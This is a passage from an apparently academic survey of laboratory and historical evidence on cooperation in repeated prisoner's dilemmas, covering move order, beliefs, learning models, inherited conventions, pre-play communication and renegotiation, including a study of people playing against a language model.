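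In experiments on pairs of people, researchers may attribute a defection after several rounds of mutual cooperation to a slip or to fear that the partner is about to defect. Some players may instead defect because they guess that the game is about to end.

#### Moving one after the other

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, kept human partners and varied the order of moves. They used the same six games as the 2011 experiment, with 540 subjects in Valencia who each played fifty supergames. Some pairs moved simultaneously, while in others one player moved first in each round and the second saw that move before replying.

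The order of moves affects the risk of cooperating but not the δ needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. If Bob moves second, he can avoid the sucker's payoff by cooperating only when Ann has. When δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, this gives him a higher payoff than always defecting, and Ann can work that out and cooperate first. On this reasoning, p* falls to 0 for both players in every game with δ above that threshold.

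Over the last twenty supergames, moving in turn raised first-round cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points in the three games where p* is 0.38, 0.72 and 0.81 under simultaneous moves. It made no significant difference where p* was already low, or in the game where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Since payoffs and δ were the same in both versions, the most plausible reason for such a large gain is that moving in turn reduces the risk of cooperating alone. The order of moves probably matters in other ways too. Ghidoni and Suetens mention an experiment by Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller in which moving in turn raised cooperation by about 20 points in a game where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

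Some defection remained even with no apparent risk. Across the six games, second movers returned their partner's cooperation between 44 and 95 per cent of the time, and the rate was well below 100 per cent in two of the games where returning it was the better choice for a Grim player. In the games most favourable to cooperation, a few subjects made most of the defections. A few others accounted for most of the returned cooperation in the game where it did not pay. If everyone made mistakes at the same rate, these choices would not be concentrated in a few subjects, so Ghidoni and Suetens conclude that players differ in how much they like to cooperate.

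#### Learning algorithms

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, recruited 1,847 people online and assigned each to one of three kinds of opponent. Some played other people, some played a program that copied the choices of human participants in the same game, and the rest played a program that had learned, by trial and error against the copying program, to earn as much as it could. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. The payoffs give g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.8, so cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 0.375 and Grim is risk dominant from 0.583. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round, excluding each person's first three supergames.

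| δ | p* | Against people | Against the copying program | Against the profit-maximising program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53 | 31 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77 | 65 | 57 |

When people played other people, cooperation did not come close to showing the sharp divide that risk dominance suggests. Below the threshold, 47 per cent cooperated, compared with 16 per cent by the seventh supergame in the pooled laboratory data. Blonski and colleagues suggest that their online participants have less formal training than the students who usually take part, so a curve fitted to one population may not fit another.

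The profit-maximising program always opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85 and never at the two lower values. Blonski and colleagues interpret this as the program having learned the risk-dominance threshold from data alone. But the experiment had only three values of δ, so a program that switched at any point between 0.55 and 0.85 would have behaved the same way.

At δ = 0.85, 43 per cent of people still opened with defection against a program that always opened with cooperation. People had little reason to change, because they averaged about 87 against the program, close to the 90 each player would have earned from mutual cooperation. The program averaged 56. One player earns 120 more than the other only when defecting alone, so people must have defected alone in about a quarter of rounds or more. These payoffs make it harder to read the opening defections as a failure to cooperate when there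 was nothing to fear.

### What people believe about their partners

p* is the confidence a player needs, not the confidence they have. Experimenters can measure the latter by asking, and by paying subjects for accurate answers. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had subjects state in each round how likely the partner was to cooperate. Some subjects played supergames with δ = 7/8 and others played games of exactly eight rounds.

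Subjects' beliefs were mostly accurate and took the future into account. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects in the game with a random ending thought their partner was over 95 per cent likely to cooperate again. After the same history, subjects who knew that the next round was the last put the chance below 60 per cent. Subjects who cooperated in round one while their partner defected lowered their estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate next by more than 40 percentage points on average.

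The errors were small, but at the start of games with a random ending, subjects were too pessimistic about their partners, so some probably defected when cooperating would have earned them more. Subjects' expectations also stayed far apart. In 58 per cent of cases, a subject's first-round belief differed by more than 20 points from the rate of cooperation the subject had experienced. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, experience does not settle these disagreements because the situations that would distinguish common strategies rarely arise. Given their beliefs, most types of player chose a strategy that was best or nearly best among those considered.

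In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) instead asked subjects which strategies for the whole repeated game they expected others to choose. The answers strongly predicted who cooperated, and subjects expected more cooperation when the return to cooperating was higher. This may partly explain why p* predicts cooperation as well as it does. Better terms for cooperation lower p*, so a player needs less confidence that others will cooperate, and they also seem to make players more confident.

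These findings are compatible with the many mistakes that subjects made against robots, because the tasks differed. Aoyagi and colleagues' subjects kept the same δ for the whole session and had time to settle on a rule, while subjects playing robots had to judge in each supergame whether a new δ was high enough. People can choose sensibly in one familiar game and still respond poorly when δ keeps changing.

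### Intelligence and concern for others

Players with the same beliefs may differ in how well they work out what to do. Eugenio Proto and colleagues, in a study that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, divided subjects by their scores on an intelligence test. With a high δ, the two groups behaved alike in the first supergame, but only the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate. With a lower δ there was no such difference.

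The robot experiment partly fits this. Duffy and colleagues gave their subjects seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored well earned more, made fewer pointless attempts to cooperate after defecting, and responded more to δ. Low scorers were influenced by how patient they said they were in general, which should not have mattered in this task. High scorers were also more likely to snipe, so cleverness does not always lead to steadier cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette, writing when few such studies existed, concluded that there was no robust evidence that intelligence systematically affects behavior where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

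Concern for others seems to matter mainly where cooperation is not in a player's own interest. Anna Dreber and colleagues compared play in repeated games with giving in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with a stranger. Subjects who gave more also cooperated more in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Where it could, generosity made no difference, and most subjects said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

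Results from games against algorithms are consistent with this. At δ = 0.4, where trying to cooperate is not worth the risk, people cooperated 15 percentage points less often with a program that copied human choices than with humans. The program was about as likely to cooperate as a person, so the difference comes from how people feel about machines or what they expect of them.

Reuben and Suetens (2011) separated motives more directly by letting subjects choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Cooperation could not be an equilibrium with their payoffs, so kindness should have mattered most in this game. Subjects cooperated more when the game might continue, and Reuben and Suetens conclude that the most common motive was strategic. When subjects knew that the round was the last and that their partner was cooperating, few cooperated in return.

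## Past play and precedent

When lasting cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria, payoffs alone cannot explain why one pair cooperates and another does not, but past play may. Players react to earlier moves in the current game and bring expectations from games with previous partners. They may also belong to a group that settled long ago on how its members treat each other.

### The record within one game

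Suppose Ann and Bob both play Grim with the running payoffs, and after several rounds of cooperation Ann defects once by mistake. Both then defect forever, and each can expect $44 from the next round on instead of $80. The payoffs and δ are unchanged, and both players would still prefer to cooperate, but the change in the record of past moves is enough to shift them from one equilibrium to the other.

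Forgiving rules limit the damage. Under one called win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After Ann's mistake, both defect once and then cooperate again. The table compares four rules by what each player can expect from the round after the mistake.

| Rule both players follow | Ann's total | Bob's total | Does it deter a deliberate defection? |
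|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | $44.00 | $44.00 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | $54.29 | $69.71 | Yes, if Ann believes Bob will retaliate |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | $64.25 | $64.25 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | $71.00 | $71.00 | No |

A strategy that limits the losses from a mistake also does less to deter deliberate defection. Under win-stay, lose-shift, defecting costs Ann only $6.75 in future payoffs, less than the $9 she gains from it. Shorter punishments also make it riskier to cooperate first, because they raise the belief threshold p*.

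In laboratory experiments, pairs seldom return to mutual cooperation after a one-sided defection. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) pools 161 sessions and reports how often subjects cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. They cooperated 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 5 per cent after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player cooperated, the rate was 31 per cent for that player and 33 per cent for the defector. If partners chose independently at these rates, a one-sided defection would lead back to mutual cooperation about 18 per cent of the time and to mutual defection the other 82 per cent. Some pairs will do better, since the rates are averages over people with different strategies.

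### Experience with earlier partners

Subjects' experience in earlier supergames affects how they play with a new partner, even though the two have no history together. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found in their 1978 experiment if the subjects had played many supergames. The payoffs have g = ℓ = 0.5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3. The table gives the estimated percentage of subjects who cooperate in the first round.

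| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supergame | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first supergame and 61 by the fifteenth. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, where subjects played only one supergame at each δ, the difference was 17 points. The weak response of beginners may be why early researchers doubted that repetition mattered much.

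In the pooled data, cooperation rises with experience over a session where Grim is risk dominant and falls where it is not. Cooperation can diverge even between sessions with the same payoffs. In their 2011 experiment with six games, Dal Bó and Fréchette found less cooperation at the end than at the start in three of the nine sessions where Grim is risk dominant.

Chance encounters account for some of this drift. In the pooled data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually playing someone else. The effect ranged from 7 to 15 points in five of the six games in the 2011 experiment, but was 34 points in the game with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75. Subjects also cooperated more after a long supergame, by about 6 points if it had lasted fifteen rounds instead of five. A previous partner's behaviour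 is evidence about the other people in the room, but the length of a supergame is random and doesn't help predict the length of the next one. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer nevertheless found in 2022 that cooperation was still higher later in a session if the early supergames had happened to run long.

#### Learning what partners do

Under belief learning, players estimate how common each strategy is, revise the estimate after each partner, and choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's version, subjects believe that everyone plays either Tit-for-tat or Always Defect, and they infer which one a partner is using from the partner's first move.

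Suppose Ann starts as if she had already met two Tit-for-tat players and two defectors, so she gives Tit-for-tat a probability of 1/2. With the running payoffs, she should cooperate if that probability is above 1/3, the belief threshold p*. If her next two partners defect, her estimate falls to 2/6, exactly the threshold. A third defector lowers it to 2/7, and she starts opening with defection. Her new partners then meet a defector and lower their own estimates. If Ann had met three cooperators instead, her estimate would have risen to 5/7. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that when beliefs start close to the threshold, a few early encounters could lead to very different behaviour in the long run.

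In this example, the player counts every past partner equally, which theorists call fictitious play. At the other extreme, a player considers only the latest partner. The model allows any weighting in between. It also adds some randomness to choices, and that randomness can shrink with experience.

#### Learning what has paid

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use reinforcement learning instead. Their subjects have no beliefs about partners and simply become more likely to repeat an opening move that has paid well. The probability that a subject opens with cooperation is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

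x = −0.268 + 1.291Δ + E.

Δ is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), and E stands for experience and starts at 0. After each supergame, the model adds 0.182 times the subject's total normalised payoff to E if the subject opened with cooperation, and subtracts the same amount if the subject opened with defection. In the running example Δ is 0.083, so a beginner cooperates with probability 46 per cent. The table shows how a first supergame of four rounds would change this probability.

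| What happens in the four rounds | Ann's total payoff | Her next probability of opening with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 4 | 64% |
| Ann cooperates alone once, then both defect | −1 | 42% |
| Ann defects alone once, then both defect | 2 | 37% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 46% |

The two kinds of learner respond differently in the third row. A belief learner who defects against a cooperator raises their estimate of how common cooperators are and moves towards cooperation. A reinforcement learner moves away from cooperation because defection earned a high payoff.

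Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model by predicting average cooperation in sessions that they had not used to estimate it. Its squared error was 73 per cent lower than that of a constant prediction, compared with 63 per cent lower for the belief-learning model. This is only limited evidence against belief learning, because the two models also differ in how subjects play after round one. The belief learners follow Tit-for-tat or Always Defect, with occasional mistakes, while the reinforcement learners play semi-grim, cooperating about a third of the time after a one-sided defection. When the reinforcement learners were restricted to Grim, Tit-for-tat and Always Defect, the improvement fell to 66 per cent, and the model was slightly worse than the belief-learning model at predicting how cooperation changed over a session. Most of the reinforcement-learning model's advantage therefore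 seems to come from its description of later rounds.

The model also suggests how long luck can matter. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 players for 10,000 supergames in each of the six games from the 2011 experiment. In the game with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5, where Grim is only modestly risk dominant, the middle 90 per cent of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0 to 79 per cent. In the game where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, the range was 0 to 4 per cent. The simulated players all follow the same learning rule, so the groups differ only in who met whom, the players' random choices and the lengths of the supergames. Larger groups average out some of this luck, but even with 1,000 players the range in the first of these two games was 24 to 60 per cent.

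No laboratory session has come close to 10,000 supergames, so these figures depend on the model. Real sessions show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. When δ exceeded the risk-dominance threshold by at most 0.15, the middle 90 per cent of sessions had average cooperation between 15 and 70 per cent. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the range was 3 to 26 per cent.

### When the game changes

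If habits or expectations formed in one game carry over to the next, a group that has learned to cooperate might keep cooperating when the payoffs become less favorable to it. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, tested this by changing only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It was 25 or 30 cents in the prisoner's dilemmas and 10 or 15 in the stag hunts, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator even in a single round. In every game, mutual cooperation earned 20 cents, mutual defection 10, and cooperating alone nothing.

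The 140 subjects played in groups of ten and met a random member of the group in each round, with δ = 5/6. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemmas even with changing partners, because players who meet a defector can start defecting against everyone, which spreads defection through the group. Michihiro Kandori described this kind of punishment in 1992. Each group played about thirty rounds of one game, about thirty of the other, and then the first again. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

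| Order of games (payoff for defecting alone) | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), prisoner's dilemma (30) | 11 | 99 | 9 |
| Stag hunt (10), prisoner's dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99 | 7 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), prisoner's dilemma (25) | 10 | 63 | 12 |
| Stag hunt (15), prisoner's dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68 | 5 | 67 |

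Precedents mostly failed to carry over. Groups that had almost always cooperated in the stag hunt cooperated 7 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma that followed, slightly less than groups without that experience. Groups used to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated at once in the easier stag hunt. Subjects expected these changes. When the payoff for defecting alone fell from 30 to 10 cents, the average forecast of how many others would cooperate rose from 56 to 89 per cent before anyone had played the new game.

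Two of the fourteen groups were exceptions, and in both, defection carried over. Both played the more similar pair of games, in which defecting alone earned 15 cents in one game and 25 in the other. One group had defected in the prisoner's dilemma and kept defecting in the stag hunt, where it cooperated only 9 per cent of the time. The other drifted into defection in the stag hunt at the start and never returned to cooperation. Duffy and Fehr found no group that took a cooperative precedent from the stag hunt into the prisoner's dilemma.

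This was a demanding test for cooperative precedents. In a group of ten with changing partners, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a best reply only if a player expects all nine others to cooperate, while players in a fixed pair need much less confidence that their partner will cooperate. Subjects also saw both payoff tables from the start, one in red and one in black, and may have felt that the experimenters wanted them to play the two games differently. Other experiments have found that precedents transfer. In 2000, Marc Knez and Colin Camerer reported more cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma after groups had learned to coordinate efficiently in another game.

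Past play mattered more when the payoffs stayed the same. The four groups that began with the 15-cent stag hunt cooperated 24, 71, 85 and 97 per cent of the time in the first stage. All four then defected almost throughout the prisoner's dilemma. When the stag hunt returned, they cooperated 11, 80, 95 and 99 per cent of the time, roughly their old levels. Who happened to be in each group may explain some of this, but early experience probably contributed too, since in this stag hunt defecting is safer and cooperating pays more if others do it.

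Boczoń and colleagues changed the size of the group instead, again within a single session. Subjects played ten supergames in pairs and then moved to groups of four, or the other way round, while the cost of cooperating stayed at $9. Among those who moved from four to two, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18 to 60 per cent and was still at 58 per cent ten supergames later. Those who moved from two to four kept cooperating at first, but cooperation then declined, and by the last supergame only 17 per cent cooperated in the first round.

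Boczoń and colleagues found no evidence that behaviour was sticky in the long run. Subjects who moved to larger groups had not quite finished adjusting, however, since those who had played in fours from the beginning cooperated only 3.5 per cent of the time in the last five supergames. The difference in speed makes sense if people see at once that a smaller group is safer but give up on a larger one only after a few disappointments. Past play may matter more when group size changes gradually. Boczoń and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that grew gradually coordinated differently from groups that were large from the start.

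### Conventions that groups inherit

Laboratory groups last an hour or two, and their members share no past. In *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society*, Avner Greif (1994) studied two groups of medieval merchants whose members did share a past. Both groups needed agents to sell goods overseas, and the agents could easily steal the goods. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, expected everyone in their group to refuse to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. Genoese merchants in the twelfth century expected only the cheated merchant to punish the agent.

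In Greif's model, merchants may expect one another to boycott a known cheat or to ignore an agent's past, and either expectation sustains itself. A merchant keeps an agent honest by paying a wage high enough that the agent would not risk losing the job. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Each Maghribi merchant therefore had a selfish reason to join the boycott. If other merchants ignore an agent's past, as Greif thinks the Genoese did, a known cheat costs no more to employ than anyone else, and merchants have no reason to gather information about agents.

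Greif argues that these expectations also guided how the merchants adapted as trade expanded. The Maghribis went on hiring agents from their own group, while the Genoese hired outsiders and relied more on formal contracts and courts. On this view, precedents carry over to new situations, unlike in Duffy and Fehr's experiment. Nobody told the merchants the payoffs in these new situations, which may have made familiar expectations a more useful guide.

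Robert Putnam (1993), in *Making Democracy Work*, applied similar reasoning to whole regions. In 1970 Italy created regional governments with much the same formal powers across most of the country, and those in the north generally worked better than those in the south. Putnam linked the difference to habits of civic life, such as joining associations and reading newspapers, and traced these back to the self-governing towns of the medieval north and the centralised Norman kingdom in the south. Contributing is worthwhile for people who expect their neighbours to contribute, but not for people who expect to be exploited, and either expectation can persist in a region for centuries.

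Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, modelled how a region stuck with distrust might escape its history. Each person plays a coordination game with someone from the previous generation and someone from the next, and has only unclear information about what the previous generation did. Early behaviour fixes the norm if people care mostly about matching their predecessors, but its influence wears off if they care more about matching their successors.

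The model occasionally includes a prominent person whose choice all later generations can see. If this person cooperates, the next generation knows it and knows that its successors will too, which makes cooperation less risky for everyone. A prominent person who cares enough about the future therefore has a reason to cooperate even after a long history of defection, and can overturn the norm. An ordinary person who made the same choice would influence few others, because hardly anyone would see it.

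These accounts are all hard to confirm from historical evidence, because groups with different pasts usually face different payoffs as well. Southern Italy was poorer than the north, and in some places organised crime made it dangerous to rely on strangers. If a lone cooperator loses more there, or relationships are less likely to last, newcomers with no memory of the Norman kingdom would have good reason to defect too. Greif's merchants also lived under different conditions, since the Genoese governed their own city and the Maghribi traders were a minority under Muslim rulers.

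Duffy and Fehr's subjects went from almost complete cooperation to almost none when a single payoff changed, so even modest differences in payoffs could produce regional contrasts as sharp as Putnam's. The best evidence that history matters would come from groups that face the same payoffs after different pasts, which historians can rarely find but experimenters can create. The past may also affect cooperation by changing the payoffs. A region that has cooperated for centuries may have built better courts through that cooperation, and these make it safer to cooperate now, even for people who know nothing of its history.

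## Communication and renegotiation

Players who share no past can still try to agree on how to play. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that do not directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. These messages also leave the discount factor δ unchanged, so they can help players cooperate only by changing what the players expect of each other.

### Why a player might believe a promise

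Suppose Ann tells Bob before round one that she will play Grim and suggests he do the same. If Bob believes her, he should play Grim too, because against a Grim player he earns $80 with Grim and $62 with Always Defect. If Ann expects Bob to believe her, she should keep her word for the same reason. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, treat messages as credible when each player would want to carry out their own proposal if the other believed it, and the two proposals are compatible. Players whose messages meet both conditions have agreed on a Nash equilibrium.

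Such an agreement has to cover what happens if someone cheats, because a partner who would go on cooperating after a defection is easy to exploit. Cartels seem to understand this. In a 1985 case against wood pulp producers, the European Commission quoted a document from Finncell, the joint sales organisation of the Finnish producers. Finncell promised to respect the dominance of the Spanish firm ENCE in Spain if ENCE raised its prices in other countries, and warned that it would reconsider if it heard of low prices again.

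Ann and Bob need to believe each other only partly. With the running payoffs, Grim is the better choice for either player who thinks the other is at least 1/3 likely to play it (the belief threshold p*).

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may give the listener no information. In his stag hunt, described earlier, a player who intends to defect still prefers a partner who cooperates, because a defector gets a payoff of 8 if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects. Honest and dishonest players would therefore make the same promise, and the listener could not tell them apart. Aumann wanted messages to be "self-signalling", meaning that the sender wants the listener to believe the message only if it is true.

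Aumann's objection applies to every repeated prisoner's dilemma. If Ann plans to defect in every round, she earns $62 against a Grim player and $44 against another defector, so she gains $18 by persuading Bob to play Grim. In normalised units the gain is 1 + g, which is positive for any payoffs and any δ. Cooper and Kühn therefore note that no collusion game can satisfy Aumann's requirement.

The objection is weaker if Ann expects Bob to believe her, because she then earns $80 by keeping her promise and $62 by breaking it. Lying earns her more only if she thinks Bob is less than 1/3 likely to play Grim even after hearing her message. She has good reason to think so in a group where everyone ignores promises, but not in one where everyone believes them. Both habits sustain themselves, so theory alone cannot settle whether talk leads to cooperation. According to Cooper and Kühn, Joseph Farrell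 and Matthew Rabin pointed out in 1996 that Aumann's requirement leads to unlikely predictions about talk in stag hunts. The experiments below also suggest that the requirement is too strict.

### Chat before the first round

If talk makes players more confident without making them certain, the δ needed for cooperation should fall somewhere between two thresholds from earlier sections. For a player who believes with probability p that the partner will play Grim, Grim is the better choice if

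δ ≥ (pg + (1 − p)ℓ) / (p(1 + g) + (1 − p)ℓ).

The right-hand side equals the Grim threshold when p = 1 and the risk-dominance threshold when p = 1/2. For players who have talked, Andres places p between these two values, with 0.9 as an example.

To test this, Andres had 132 students in Potsdam play five supergames at δ = 0.75, with a new partner in each. Mutual cooperation paid 90 points, mutual defection 80 and defecting alone 100. Cooperating alone paid 70 in a mild version and 0 in a severe one. The mild version is the running example with payoffs in different units, so g = ℓ = 1, while the severe version raises ℓ to 8.

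| Version | Threshold without talk (p = 0.5) | Threshold after talk (p = 0.9) | Threshold under certainty (p = 1) | p* at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (ℓ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Severe (ℓ = 8) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Some pairs could type whatever they liked to each other for 60 seconds before round one, while others could not communicate. Andres also asked subjects in the first and last supergames how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate in round one. All figures below are percentages.

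| Version | Chat | Expected cooperation, first supergame | Expected cooperation, last supergame | First-round cooperation, first supergame | First-round cooperation, last supergame | First-round cooperation, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 55 | 41 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| Mild | Yes | 82 | 82 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| Severe | No | 35 | 16 | 36 | 19 | 22 |
| Severe | Yes | 85 | 69 | 87 | 70 | 78 |

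Chat raised average cooperation by 46 percentage points in the mild game and 56 in the severe one. Some doubt remained, as shown by the effect of the sucker's payoff on subjects who had talked. By the last supergame, all of them cooperated in the mild game but only 70 per cent did in the severe one. The two groups had behaved almost alike in the first supergame, so the gap developed with experience.

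Subjects' stated beliefs suggest why. After chatting, subjects in the severe game at first put the chance of cooperation at 85 per cent on average, just above the 80 per cent that p* requires. By the last supergame the average had fallen to 69 per cent. A player with that belief would need a δ of 0.82 to choose Grim, so the model predicts that the average subject would defect, yet most still cooperated. But beliefs varied widely, and some subjects were surely confident enough for the model to predict cooperation. Andres's value of 0.9 fits the overall pattern but is more optimistic than the beliefs subjects reported.

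Subjects' messages also show that some doubt remained. A computer program sorted the chats by their words into two groups, one in which subjects mostly just agreed to cooperate and another in which they also mentioned defection and often used words like "risk" and "trust". In later supergames, subjects whose chats were in the second group expected less cooperation and cooperated less.

#### Four players, and cooperation that is barely an equilibrium

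Boczoń and colleagues tested chat in the setting where cooperation had been hardest, groups of four with a $9 cost of cooperating. Subjects played ten supergames without chat, then ten in which all four members could chat freely beforehand. First-round cooperation was 3.5 per cent without chat and 98.8 per cent with it, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80.6 per cent with chat. (The paper's introduction gives the first-round rise as from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent.) They conclude that p* no longer predicts behaviour once players can make explicit agreements.

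Chat helped far less at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0.75. At 0.5, cooperation is only just an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating unless certain that all three others will. After chatting, 30 per cent of subjects cooperated in round one and 4.4 per cent in later rounds. Players saw all three of the others cooperate in only 0.2 per cent of later rounds. Promises could start some cooperation but not sustain it, which suggests that chat works mainly by helping players settle on an equilibrium that is already reasonably secure.

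Communication has some effect even when a game is played only once. In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) had 144 people play a prisoner's dilemma once without talking, and once with a new partner after a five-minute chat. Cooperation rose from 44 to 64 per cent. Expecting to chat was enough to make subjects more optimistic, and the chat itself also made them surer of their predictions. They were too trusting after the chat, putting the chance that their partner had cooperated at 79 per cent on average. A broken promise in a single game lowers the other player's payoff for only one round, whereas in a repeated game with four players it is enough to end cooperation for the whole group.

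### Talking when moves are hard to see

An agreement made before the first round may not last if players cannot see clearly whether their partners are keeping it. Suppose each player's move reaches the other as a signal that is correct 90 per cent of the time. If both always cooperate, the chance that neither receives a false signal is 81 per cent in one round and 35 per cent over five. Most pairs who keep their agreement will therefore have to decide within five rounds whether to treat a bad signal as an error or as a defection.

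Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared games in which players could see each other's true moves with games in which they saw only noisy signals. In both, talking before play led to very high cooperation at the start. Cooperation stayed high when players could see the moves. With noisy signals, it stayed high only when players could talk before every round, and it fell steadily from round to round when they could talk only at the beginning.

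Continued talk lets partners clear up misunderstandings before they lead to retaliation. In the earlier working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) found that talking made players more lenient, meaning slower to punish a bad signal, and more forgiving afterwards. Players also told each other what they had privately observed.

#### Why reports of private signals help

Talk can also help when players receive private signals. If the signals are independent, Ann learns nothing from a bad signal about what Bob has seen, and the players cannot sustain punishments without randomising. In 2016 Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that talk can solve this problem if the players' signals are more closely related when they choose the same move than when they choose different ones.

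Communication can help two firms collude when each knows only its own sales. While both charge the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together with demand. If one secretly cuts its price, the two sales figures diverge. Neither firm can detect a rival's price cut from its own sales alone, because weak demand could also cause a bad month. If the firms report their sales to each other every month, they can keep colluding while the figures are similar and start competing when they are not.

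This works only if firms have reason to report honestly. A firm that has kept to the agreed price can estimate its rival's sales well from its own, so its safest report is the truth. A firm that has cut its price would also like to report a figure close to its rival's, but its own sales are now a poor guide to that figure, so it finds it hard to produce a convincing report even though reports are free and non-binding.

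Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use such comparisons. They made both players' signals public, as though everyone had reported truthfully, and each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one version of the game, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same move and varied independently if they had not. Players could therefore cooperate until the signals differed and defect from then on. A lone defection would go unnoticed only if the signals matched, which had a 32 per cent chance of happening.

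With g = ℓ = 0.8 and δ = 0.8, as in the experiment, permanent cooperation under this rule is worth 5 in normalised units. A player who defects once gets 1.8 immediately and has a 32 per cent chance of continuing as before, for a total of 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.32 × 5 = 3.08. This is less than 5, so the rule is an equilibrium, as it would be at any δ above 0.54. In a second version of the experiment, with signals that were always independent, an ordinary Grim rule needs a δ of at least 0.81, so it narrowly fails to be an equilibrium.

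In the first version, more than half the subjects used the link between the signals, and most of these followed the unforgiving rule described above. But cooperation was no higher than in the second version, because subjects there tended to overlook bad signals. All of them could chat before play, which may help explain their leniency. Bao and colleagues show that people can draw the inference that Awaya and Krishna's theory requires, but they did not test whether firms or people would report private signals truthfully.

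### Talking to a language model

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the same payoffs as Dvorak and Fehrler but paired most of its 234 participants with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Participants knew what they were playing against. Each played seven supergames at δ = 0.8, and both sides could see every move. With these payoffs, p* is about 0.27.

Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with the model, 84 per cent when they had a single exchange with it before each supergame, and 85 per cent when they had an exchange before every round. Participants who could chat with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the model, though by the last three supergames the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

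The model cooperated in the first round of at least about 90 per cent of supergames, with or without chat. Without chat, it did so almost every time, while only 50 to 65 per cent of participants did. Chat therefore changed how people played with a partner that already tended to cooperate. The estimated share of participants who always defected fell from 40 per cent without chat to about 2 per cent with one exchange. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that more frequent chat added nothing because the model rarely defected first, so cooperation seldom needed repair.

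The sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and those in which people chatted with the model in Lancaster, so differences between the two student groups may account for some of the effect of chat. They are unlikely to explain all of the 35-point gap, which is also in line with results from pairs of people.

When people and the model had promised to cooperate as long as their partner did, they kept their word in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. They carried out threats to punish a defection only half the time when the partner did defect.

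### Calling off the punishment

Both players can gain by not carrying out a threat. Suppose Ann and Bob play Grim and Ann defects in round one. If they carry out the punishment, each can expect $44 from round two onwards. If they can talk, one of them may suggest returning to cooperation, which would be worth $80 to each, a gain of $36. But if Ann foresees this conversation, she expects defecting to give her $29 in round one and cooperation after that, for a total of 29 + 0.75 × 80 = $89. Cooperating throughout would give her only $80, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate in round one.

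Subgame perfection does not rule out Grim on these grounds, because it considers only whether one player can gain by deviating alone, and cancelling a punishment takes both players. Game theorists call this joint change of plan renegotiation. To prevent it, Andres allowed chat only before round one.

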